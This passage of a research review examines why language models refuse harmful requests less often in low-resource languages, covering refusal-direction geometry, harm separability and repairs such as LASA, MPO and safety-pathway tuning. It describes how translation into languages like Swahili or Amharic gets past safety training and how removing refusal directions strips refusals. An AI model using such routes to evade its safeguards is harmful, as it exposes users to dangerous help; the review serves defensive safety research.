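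Filtering may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, but the studies also used different languages and requests. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from one fixed layer, which could have missed similarity in other layers, as in Bashkir. The models also split Amharic into many small tokens, which could distort its activations. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations affected refusals.

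Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, so that wording gave fewer clues. They compared the directions in the activations that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in each language. Even in high-resource languages, these were 40–65° from the English ones, and in Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese they were close to 90° from them. The way models detect harm therefore seems to vary more between languages than the direction that leads to refusal does.

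### More than one dimension of refusal

Low cosine similarity between two languages' refusal directions doesn't prove that a model refuses by different mechanisms in each, because refusal directions vary a good deal even within English. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request or one with missing information. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Llama's Swahili refusal direction is therefore about as close to its English one as the directions for two kinds of English refusal are to each other.

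Strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused. So if a German direction can produce refusals in Thai, that is fairly weak evidence that German and Thai refusals work alike. Weakening a direction is a more specific test. When Joad and colleagues weakened the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

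Other studies differ on how many dimensions refusal has, partly because they measure different things. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, in which every direction affected refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the fewest dimensions needed to control refusal reliably. One was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five were too few for refusals in general, including those of a model told to decline every request.

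Refusal may depend so heavily on one direction because the training examples are repetitive. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction in a small OLMo model partly to training on the first words of refusals. When more of the examples began in different ways, refusal spread over more dimensions. Training on stock openings may therefore produce both the single direction and the shallowness of safety training.

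Only one of the English dimensions seems to carry over to other languages. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five dimensions in each of three models and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were along each. Along the first, the distance in Qwen was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages; in Llama, it was 2.8 in English and averaged 0.75 in other languages. Along the other four, the average distance outside English was near zero or negative, even though the fitting method favoured dimensions that worked across languages. Even the first dimension barely separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili and the lowest-resource languages. A harmful request may therefore have several ways to trigger a refusal in English but at most one weak way in Zulu.

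## Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

A model recognises harmful requests, in the sense used here, if they produce measurably different activations from harmless ones. This doesn't imply awareness. When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but only in the second could developers fix the model without teaching it more Swahili.

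A model can also miss the harm because it hasn't understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* describes a test in which models summarised the goal of each harmful request in English. Four models with 3–14 billion parameters got 99.2% of the goals right when the request was in English, but only 10.0–48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The other models tested got 60.1–94.7% right in those languages. Noticing harm may take less understanding than writing a summary, since a single word such as "bomb" can be enough.

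### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. Ten of the languages were high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | High-resource (%) | Medium-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) |
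|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

Not all the remaining replies were harmful, because the AI judge was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers refusals in African languages, avoids this ambiguity with a scoring rule that separates replies in which the model handled the risk from replies that are harmless only because the model failed to answer.

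To test whether the models' activations reflected the harm, the researchers computed a single refusal direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it from the activations cut refusals in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. They then used this direction to give every request a harm score.

Separability was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance in all of them, including several in which a model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Increasing activity along the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models mostly contained the information about harm but did not use it to refuse.

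### High separability with few refusals

A model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. For example, suppose harm scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses every request that scores above 2.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 0 | −2 |
| Separability | 0.998 | 0.993 |
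| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 31% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0.003% |

Separability is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. With averages $\mu_H$ and $\mu_S$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and refusal threshold $t$,

$$\text{separability} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_S}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{refusal of a harmful request}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - t}{\sigma}\right).$$

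The harmful and harmless groups are almost as easy to separate in the other language as in English, because the distance between them is 3.5 points, compared with 4 in English. Refusal depends on where the harmful group lies relative to the threshold. The average harmful request is 2 points above the threshold in English but half a point below it in the other language, so the model answers most harmful requests in that language even though its activations distinguish them almost perfectly from harmless ones.

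Lowering the threshold to −0.25, halfway between the two groups, would make the model refuse 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones in the other language. But the same threshold would make it refuse 60% of harmless requests in English, so each language needs its own threshold.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

For each low-resource language, Aziz and colleagues took a few harmful and harmless requests and chose the threshold that classified them best. One or two of each kind were often enough to improve the classification of new requests, because a threshold is a single number. In the example above, a threshold halfway between the scores of one harmful and one harmless request would typically be about 0.7 away from the ideal. If it were 0.7 too high, it would still catch 85% of harmful requests. A direction consists of thousands of numbers, and directions computed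 from the same few examples usually classified requests worse than the direction from high-resource languages with a new threshold.

Classifying requests better doesn't change how the model replies, so the researchers added an intervention that changes the model's activations but not its weights. The intervention adds the refusal direction to the activations if the classifier, which combines ten directions, labels a request harmful, and removes that direction if the classifier labels the request harmless.

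The measure of success was selective refusal, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. With the new method, using 32 examples of each kind per language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, a score of 54.5. The best competing method, CAST, which also changes activations only when a request meets a condition, scored 33.6. The unmodified models averaged about 34, so CAST brought no improvement, while the new method gained about 20 points.

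| Model | Unmodified | Examples from high-resource languages only | With 32 local examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma made most of their gains without any examples in the language being tested, so the push towards refusal mattered more for them than a new threshold for each language. Llama needed those examples, and the intervention made it worse without them.

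The method also worked on harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in five Indonesian language varieties. The unmodified models refused 6–16% of these requests, and with the intervention they refused 60–89%. The classifier missed about 5%, but the test contained no harmless requests, so a classifier that labelled everything harmful would have missed none.

In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier had labelled harmful but the model still didn't refuse after the push. Qwen's results in Amharic were extreme. The classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were caught and still not refused after the push. Some of those replies may have been gibberish, since native speakers who worked with Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen's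 Amharic output was badly corrupted.

### Whether the scores had only shifted

The models refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages but 9.8% in low-resource ones. If the scores had only shifted downward, this rate should have fallen too, as in the invented example. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, because Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests, close to the 43.5% of harmful ones it refused. Without Yoruba, the low-resource average was still 6.5%. Either the two groups of scores overlapped more in the low-resource languages, or the models sometimes declined for other reasons, such as not understanding the request.

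The refusal rates themselves give a rough estimate of how much worse the models distinguished the two kinds of request. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the groups in standard deviations is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_H) - \Phi^{-1}(p_S),$$

where $p_H$ and $p_S$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not this distance. For the average rates, it falls from about 3.5 in high-resource languages to 1.1 in low-resource ones. A shifted threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation.

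The same calculation can help test whether models recognise harm without acting on it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared detectors that read a model's activations with the model's own refusals, in 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors were no better. A method that seems to uncover hidden knowledge of harm may therefore only make the model more likely to refuse any request.

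In the experiment by Aziz and colleagues, the intervention seems to have done more than make the models readier to refuse. It raised the distance from 1.1 to about 1.6. The models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. If they had only become readier to refuse, they would have refused about 50% of harmful requests at that same rate for harmless ones. The estimate is rough because it pools three models and six languages, but it suggests that the activations held some information about harm that the models' replies didn't reflect.

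How clearly a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. Aziz and colleagues used only ordinary instructions, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* challenges their conclusion for that reason. When the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, a classifier trained on Qwen's English activations reached a separability of 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. When the harmless requests resembled harmful ones, another English-trained classifier reached 0.993 in French but only 0.786 in Swahili, 0.791 in Telugu and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to chance. Results for a second model, Aya Expanse, were similar.

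Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally close to the originals when translated back into English, but separability fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Splitting words into many small tokens may account for part of the drop, though nine languages are too few to tell.

These classifiers were trained only in English, so they could also fail if Amharic activations carry information about harm along other directions. Ifebi and colleagues allowed for this by training a separate classifier in each language. Separability was at least 0.85 for Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, but close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Qwen refused only 4% of the harmful Swahili requests, so its activations seem to have contained information about harm that it didn't use.

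Ifebi and colleagues made their harmless requests by replacing the harmful phrases in harmful ones, for example changing a letter "inciting violence" to one "encouraging peace". A classifier could tell the two kinds of request apart by spotting unpleasant words, without judging what the user wants.

### The English refusal signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion from Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They measured how much of the English refusal signal remained in each language. If $d_{\text{en}}$ and $d_L$ are the refusal directions for English and for language $L$, then

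$$\text{retained signal} = 100 \times \frac{d_{\text{en}} \cdot d_L}{d_{\text{en}} \cdot d_{\text{en}}}.$$

This is the gap between the average harm scores of harmful and harmless requests in the other language, as a percentage of the gap in English. It would be 87.5% in the invented example, where the gaps were 3.5 and 4. A negative value means harmless requests had the higher average score.

Each cell gives the retained signal for literal translations, then for the culturally adapted versions.

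| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Swahili in Llama is again the exception, the only case above 10%. Native speakers also judged Llama's refusals to be better in Swahili than in the other three languages. For example, Llama avoided helping with a fake bank account in Swahili, whether the request was literal or adapted.

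Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand harmful requests but fail to connect that understanding to refusal. The retained signal can't show this, because it would be low whether a model missed the harm or represented it along a different direction. Their main example is Mistral's reply in Swahili, which offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. But the note printed with that reply describes the model's understanding of the request as limited.

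### Literal and culturally adapted requests

Cultural adaptation made little difference. It lowered the retained signal in 10 of the 12 combinations of language and model, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points, so the failure seems to come mostly from the change of language. As with the refusal probabilities, though, the signal was usually already too small to fall much further. It was substantial only for Swahili in Llama, where adaptation had almost no effect.

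Some adaptations were also slight. In the request about a fake bank account, the Swahili word *bandia* ("fake") became *feki*, a borrowing from English. Others seem to have changed the meaning. A Hausa question about whether American Indians are less capable became one about people from India who were born in America.

The researchers also report that the refusal directions for literal and adapted requests were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.95–0.996. The similarities are high partly because both directions were computed by subtracting the same average for harmless requests. Suppose the literal direction is $(10, 1)$ and the adapted one is $(10, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if the English refusal direction is $(0, 1)$, literal requests have a positive signal and adapted ones a negative signal. Qwen's results in Hausa follow this pattern, with a cosine similarity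 of 0.95 and signals of opposite sign.

### Why the two studies disagree

A weak signal can still rank requests well if the scores vary little. If the gap in English is $G$, another language retains a fraction $R$ of it, and scores in that language have a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$, then

$$\text{separability} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R\,G}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_L}\right).$$

If the English gap is 4 and the other language retains 10% of it, the gap in that language is 0.4. Separability is then 0.61 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.998 if it is 0.1. It reaches 0.85 only if the standard deviation is below about 0.27. The same activations can therefore retain little of the signal and still be highly separable.

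But this can't explain the negative signals. If scores follow a bell curve and harmless requests score higher than harmful ones on average, separability is below 0.5 however little the scores vary. The two studies share two models and two languages, so their results can be compared.

| Model and language | Retained signal, literal requests (Oppong and colleagues, %) | Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues, %) |
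|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2 | 4.4 |

Llama in Swahili has the highest figure in both columns, so the retained signal seems to be related to behaviour. But three of the four signals are negative, while Aziz and colleagues found separability well above chance in every language, so at least one of the studies must have measured something besides harm.

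Oppong and colleagues measured these figures at layer 16 in both Llama and Qwen, while Aziz and colleagues measured theirs at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues also computed their direction from ten languages pooled together, while Oppong and colleagues used only English.

The choice of harmless requests may matter more. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless instructions into every language, so any other differences between these and the harmful requests, such as subject or length, were much the same in every language and could raise separability. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless texts from different collections for different languages. The Twi texts, for example, came from a collection of English–Twi translations. Their refusal direction for each language therefore mixes the effect of harm with other differences between the harmful and harmless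 texts, and those differences may not be the same in Twi as in English. This could weaken the retained signal or make it negative even if a model represented harm the same way in both languages.

Aziz and colleagues therefore probably overstate how much information about harm survives, while Oppong and colleagues probably understate it. The results with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are probably closer to the truth. They suggest that Qwen's activations carry a weakened but usable signal of harm in Swahili and very little in Amharic, at least along directions learned from English.

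### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Both studies also measured activations at a point where a model's decision to refuse may obscure its recognition of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. A chat program adds a few standard tokens after the user's request to mark its end. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last added token.

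*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that, at the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the models answered were like those for harmful requests they refused. After the tokens that the chat template adds to the request, the activations were more like those for harmless requests that the models answered. The models seemed to represent the harm first and determine whether to refuse slightly later. The paper also reports that leaving out the added tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

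To check that the directions had different effects, the researchers gave the model harmless requests and asked whether each one could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may simply make words like "No" more likely. They also trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the models' internal signal for harm barely changed, which is further evidence that the signals are separate.

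Aziz et al. and Oppong et al. both measured harm at the final token of the input. A low score there might mean only that the model isn't about to refuse, even if it detected the harm a few tokens earlier. Ifebi et al. measured both points in many languages, and the results differed between models. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal (correlations of −0.68 and −0.79), but in Qwen they tended to have a stronger one (0.53).

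The clearest case of a model recognising harmful requests without refusing them is Sarvam-30B, which was built for English and Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compared each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the vectors separating the two kinds of request were nearly parallel in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Their length was 22–25 in the Indian languages and 37.4 in English. By the measure Oppong and colleagues used, the Indian languages therefore retained about 53–60% of the English signal.

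The harm directions were almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal, so a model could represent harm well without refusing. Adding the harm direction at each token the model wrote made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction once had no lasting effect, because the change faded within about two layers.

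Sarvam-30B probably learned Hindi and Tamil much better than most models learn Yoruba or Zulu. A good explanation for its failures in Hindi and Tamil is that it recognises harmful requests but doesn't use that recognition to refuse them. This probably also explains some of other models' failures in Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, the models may have no clear signal of harm to act on, since even classifiers trained in the language did little better than chance in the later layers.

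## Repairs that test the explanations

If a model's activations already carry information about harm in Swahili, developers should be able to make it refuse in Swahili without showing it any Swahili refusals, but they will have to supply some if the gap exists because those examples are missing. Several groups have built repairs that test these predictions, although most aimed to make models safer rather than to explain the gap. Each result depends on what the repair changed and whether the training included the language tested.

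### A harm classifier in the middle layers

LASA (language-agnostic semantic alignment) comes close to a clean test. Yang and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them in ten languages.

They began by finding the layer where activations depend most on meaning and least on language. They translated the same requests into several languages and grouped the activations in two ways, once by language and once by request, so that all translations of a request fell in one group. For each layer $l$ they calculated the silhouette score of both groupings (the measure of tight, distinct clusters described earlier) and chose the layer with the largest difference:

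$$L = \arg\max_l \big(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\big).$$

A layer scoring 0.3 for meaning and 0.1 for language would therefore rank above one scoring 0.4 and 0.3. The method selected layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Next, they froze the model and trained a classifier with less than 0.3% as many parameters to label requests as harmful or harmless from the activations in that layer. The system inserts a short English text before the reply only if the classifier labels the request harmful. The text states that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Finally, Yang and colleagues trained the model to reply with this text in place. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

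For comparison, they trained the same models in the same three languages with six standard methods, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. The table shows harmful compliance rates in the two languages where the models did worst, neither of which was in the training data.

| Model and language | MultiJail, before (%) | Standard methods (%) | LASA (%) | HarmBench, before (%) | Standard methods (%) | LASA (%) |
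|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 56 | 44–57 | 13 | 86 | 56–79 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 27 | 11–19 | 5 | 52 | 14–38 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 46 | 19–38 | 8 | 58 | 23–45 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 39 | 9–17 | 5 | 65 | 15–32 | 17 |

Nearly all the rates are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 requests per language, so differences of a few points mean little. The Swahili results for Qwen differ by much more than that.

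LASA's advantage came almost entirely from Swahili and Bengali. On MultiJail, these two languages account for the whole difference between Qwen's average rate over the ten languages with the best standard method (6.4%) and with LASA (2.5%). In Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese, which were also missing from the training data, the standard methods left rates of 9% or less, and usually 3% or less. Ordinary safety training in three languages therefore transferred well to most others.

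Safety fine-tuning transferred worst to the language that Qwen knew worst. *MPO* reports that Qwen scored 31.5% on a translated MMLU exam in Swahili, not far above guessing, and 43.2% in Bengali. Llama scored about 41% in both, and the standard methods worked better in Swahili on Llama than on Qwen. This pattern fits the explanation based on scarce pretraining text. But LASA cut Qwen's rate of harmful responses in Swahili by three quarters without any extra Swahili text, so Qwen already had usable information about harm in Swahili despite knowing the language poorly.

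### What made LASA work

LASA adds a classifier and a written warning to the standard methods, and places the classifier at a particular layer. To isolate the layer's effect, Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama with the classifier at two layers nearer the input and two nearer the output. Harmful compliance rose with distance from the chosen layer. At the final layer it was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for KTO with no classifier. The warning and the classifier therefore can't explain the improvement by themselves. The same comparison in Qwen, with Swahili reported separately, would be more informative, because standard training had already worked fairly well in Llama.

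LASA's success supports the view that the middle layers carry information about harm that the model fails to use, but it is weaker evidence about why. The inserted warning works much like the English refusal openings that Qi and colleagues supplied, which were enough to make even base models refuse. LASA bypasses the model's own route from recognising harm to refusing, so it should work whether that route fails because Swahili activations are displaced or because safety training taught the model only English openings.

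The classifier also needs the model to know some Swahili. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the accuracy of an English-, Chinese- and Korean-trained classifier on Swahili requests rose with the model's Swahili exam score and then levelled off. Yang and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy in recognising harm} = c\,\big(1 - a\,e^{-b \times \text{exam score}}\big),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants chosen to fit the data. The curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation in accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models and a curve with three adjustable constants can follow six points closely. Similar fits for Thai and for Qwen3 models averaged about 90%. The general shape is plausible, though, and it implies that more pretraining text would help most in languages the model barely knows.

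LASA was less effective when a request's meaning was harder to infer. Yang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with emojis. When the emojis closely matched the original words, LASA lowered the harmful compliance rate from 29% to 3%. When the match was looser and the model had to infer the meaning, LASA lowered the rate from 33% to 11%, while ORPO, one of the standard methods, lowered it to 4%. A classifier in the middle layers can only detect meaning that the model has inferred by that point.

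Some of LASA's safe Swahili replies may not be refusals. Yang and colleagues counted any reply without unsafe content as safe, and by that count 56% of untrained Qwen's Swahili replies on MultiJail were unsafe. *MPO* counted irrelevant replies as failures and reported a failure rate of 98.1% for the same model and test. Confused replies probably account for much of the difference. The judge, GPT-4o, was also least reliable in Swahili, where it agreed with human verdicts 80% of the time, compared with 100% in English. These problems make LASA's exact result doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for the fall from 56% to 13%.

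### Tuning linked safety neurons

Miao and colleagues looked inside the network for how recognising a harmful request leads to refusing it. They gave Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers, in English and nine other languages. In each layer, they selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the refusals, then excluded any that were also among the most important for ordinary answers.

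Miao and colleagues then linked pairs of these neurons in neighbouring layers. A pair qualified if the two neurons tended to be active together, and more so on harmful requests than on harmless ones. It also qualified if resetting the earlier neuron to its usual value on harmless requests changed the later one more than resetting random neurons did. They call the resulting network a safety pathway. Each language has its own, and languages that share more links with English tended to be safer to begin with.

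To test whether these links matter, the researchers reset the neurons in them to their average activity on harmless requests. The table shows harmful compliance on AdvBench requests translated into languages other than English.

| Neurons reset | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.41 | 32.54 |
| Whole pathway | 60.29 | 82.71 |
| Random pathway of the same size | 34.25 | 32.67 |
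| Links shared with English | 52.73 | 91.67 |
| Random links, same number as shared | 31.22 | 32.33 |

The shared links matter for refusal, and much more than the shared attention units that Zhang and colleagues disabled in *Who Transfers Safety?*. But in Qwen, resetting the shared links did more damage than resetting the whole pathway that contains them, which should not happen if every link in the pathway supported refusal. Another control suggests that the connections matter as well as the individual neurons. Resetting Qwen's pathway neurons raised harmful compliance on AdvBench by 61.1 points, while resetting equally important safety neurons outside the pathway raised it by only 9.3.

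For the repair, Miao and colleagues translated harmful requests and refusals into the target languages and trained only the parameters of the English pathway, which make up between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model. Llama's harmful compliance on AdvBench fell from 48.56% to 1.35% in Swahili and from 40.12% to 2.12% in Bengali. This experiment tests which part of the network the examples need to change. Unlike LASA, it doesn't test whether refusals can transfer to a language without examples, because the training included both languages. The next table gives average rates on MultiJail after training different sets of parameters.

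| Parameters trained | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.93 | 28.11 | 31.91 |
| Random pathway | 9.61 | 26.94 | 8.96 |
| English safety pathway | 2.54 | 8.29 | 4.97 |
| All | 8.70 | 24.48 | 8.89 |

In Llama, training random parameters achieved 85% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the examples rather than from the choice of parameters. In Gemma and Qwen, the same examples helped little unless training changed the safety pathway. A shortage of refusal examples may therefore explain most of Llama's problem, while the other two models also need training that targets that pathway.

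Results from training on English alone are less consistent. Miao and colleagues found that it lowered Gemma's average MultiJail rate from 12.32% to 3.87%, not far from the 2.29% they reached with all the languages. Qwen's rate after English-only training was 23.39%, but the paper gives its starting rate as 15.17% in one place and 28.11% in another, so it isn't clear whether this was an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on attention units, training on English alone raised Gemma's rate from 7.77% to 42.88% on AdvBench and from 10.93% to 23.49% on MultiJail.

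Both groups also left one target language out of the training data at a time. Miao and colleagues still reduced Gemma's MultiJail rate in the missing language from 10.10% to 3.87%, averaged over five languages. Zhang and colleagues reduced Llama's rate in Bengali from 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the test. These experiments are closer to LASA's. However, both studies included Nepali, which is related to Bengali, among the other languages, so part of the transfer may have come from a related language rather than from English.

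### Matching the English preference for refusal

*MPO* changes what training aims for and keeps the examples the same. It measures how strongly a model prefers a safe reply $y^+$ to an unsafe one $y^-$, with each reply's log-probability divided by its length $|y|$ in tokens:

$$G = \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x).$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this reward gap averaged 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. *MPO* trains the model to make the gap for each translated example match the gap for its English original, and penalises changes to the model's English activations.

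The researchers used 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages. DPO on these pairs barely changed Llama's Swahili rate on MultiJail, but *MPO* lowered it from 37.8% to 10.8%. Supplying Swahili refusals was therefore not enough by itself, but the examples still mattered. When Yang and colleagues ran *MPO* without any Swahili data, Llama's rate was still 28% and Qwen's was 46%.

The paper attributes the improvement to the quality of the English signal, but its control experiment suggests a simpler reason. The researchers replaced the English gap with the same fixed target for every example, then measured harmful compliance on MultiJail and the quality of ordinary conversation on a scale from 1 to 10.

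| Target gap | Harmful compliance (%) | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.91 | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.91 | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.17 | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.20 | 4.99 |
| 1.58 | 5.13 | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
| Gap in the English original | 5.98 | 5.25 |

A fixed target of 1.58, the English average, worked about as well as matching each English example. Matching Arabic instead, with an average gap of 0.60, left a rate of 16.99%, and matching Bengali left 58.20%. These are roughly the rates expected from fixed targets of the same sizes. The repair seems to depend on training for a large enough preference for the safe reply, regardless of how the target is set.

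*MPO* also provides rare direct evidence on the drift penalty, which keeps changes small according to the shallow-training account. Without any penalty, harmful compliance fell to 4.87%, but the conversation score dropped to 4.86. With the usual penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities, the conversation score stayed higher, at 5.32, but harmful compliance was 42.06%, worse than before training. A weaker penalty might have balanced the two better. Still, the result shows that a penalty meant to protect a model's abilities can stop it from learning to refuse.

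### Moving activations towards English

The geometry account predicts more specifically that shifting a harmful request's activations to where English ones lie should restore refusals. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tested this by editing weights directly. They first identified the neurons most active on harmful English requests and amplified them. This made models safer in several languages but helped less in languages whose own safety neurons overlapped little with the English ones, since amplifying a pattern doesn't help much if the pattern is wrong.

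They therefore calculated a change $\Delta W$ to the weights feeding these neurons that minimises

$$\lVert X\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2.$$

$X$ holds the activations for harmful requests in the low-resource language, and $D$ is how far the safety neurons' response falls short of the English response. The first term closes that shortfall. The second discourages any effect on harmless requests, whose activations are in $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. Liang and colleagues also restrict the edit to low rank, and they can compute it in one step from a few examples.

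This method needs harmful requests in the target language but no refusals in that language. Liang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in eight languages. They report that it substantially reduced harmful compliance in low-resource languages and had little effect on reasoning. This result supports the idea that displaced activations contribute to the gap.

Bringing languages closer together in general doesn't have the same effect. *MPO* compares its method with two that align a model's representations across languages without singling out harm. CLA left Llama's average MultiJail rate almost unchanged at 30.24% but raised the Swahili rate from 37.78% to 55.56%. LENS raised the average to 49.77% and the Swahili rate to 80.32%. Better alignment across languages may have helped the models answer Swahili requests without helping them refuse harmful ones, or the extra training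 may have weakened refusals, as training on harmless data sometimes does.

### Classifiers outside the model

Developers can also screen requests or replies with a separate classifier, without changing the model. These classifiers are usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most harmful text and rarely flags harmless text. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.891 for English requests and an average of 0.879 for requests in ten Indic languages, using a classifier trained on all of them. The gap was similarly small for replies.

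Classifiers without that coverage also have a language gap. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test focused on African languages, every family of classifiers scored highest in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a classifier can score well in English but much worse in other languages because its training never tested the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard scored 0.861 on requests in 17 languages. *CREST* (2025) tries to avoid collecting data in every language by grouping 100 languages into clusters and training on 13 high-resource languages chosen from those clusters.

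A classifier that only outputs a label has no refusal openings to learn and no tendency to be helpful to overcome, so neither can explain why it does worse in another language, but uneven data or poorly shared representations can. Shallow refusals may widen the gap between languages in chat models, but a gap can arise without them.

### Side effects and missing tests

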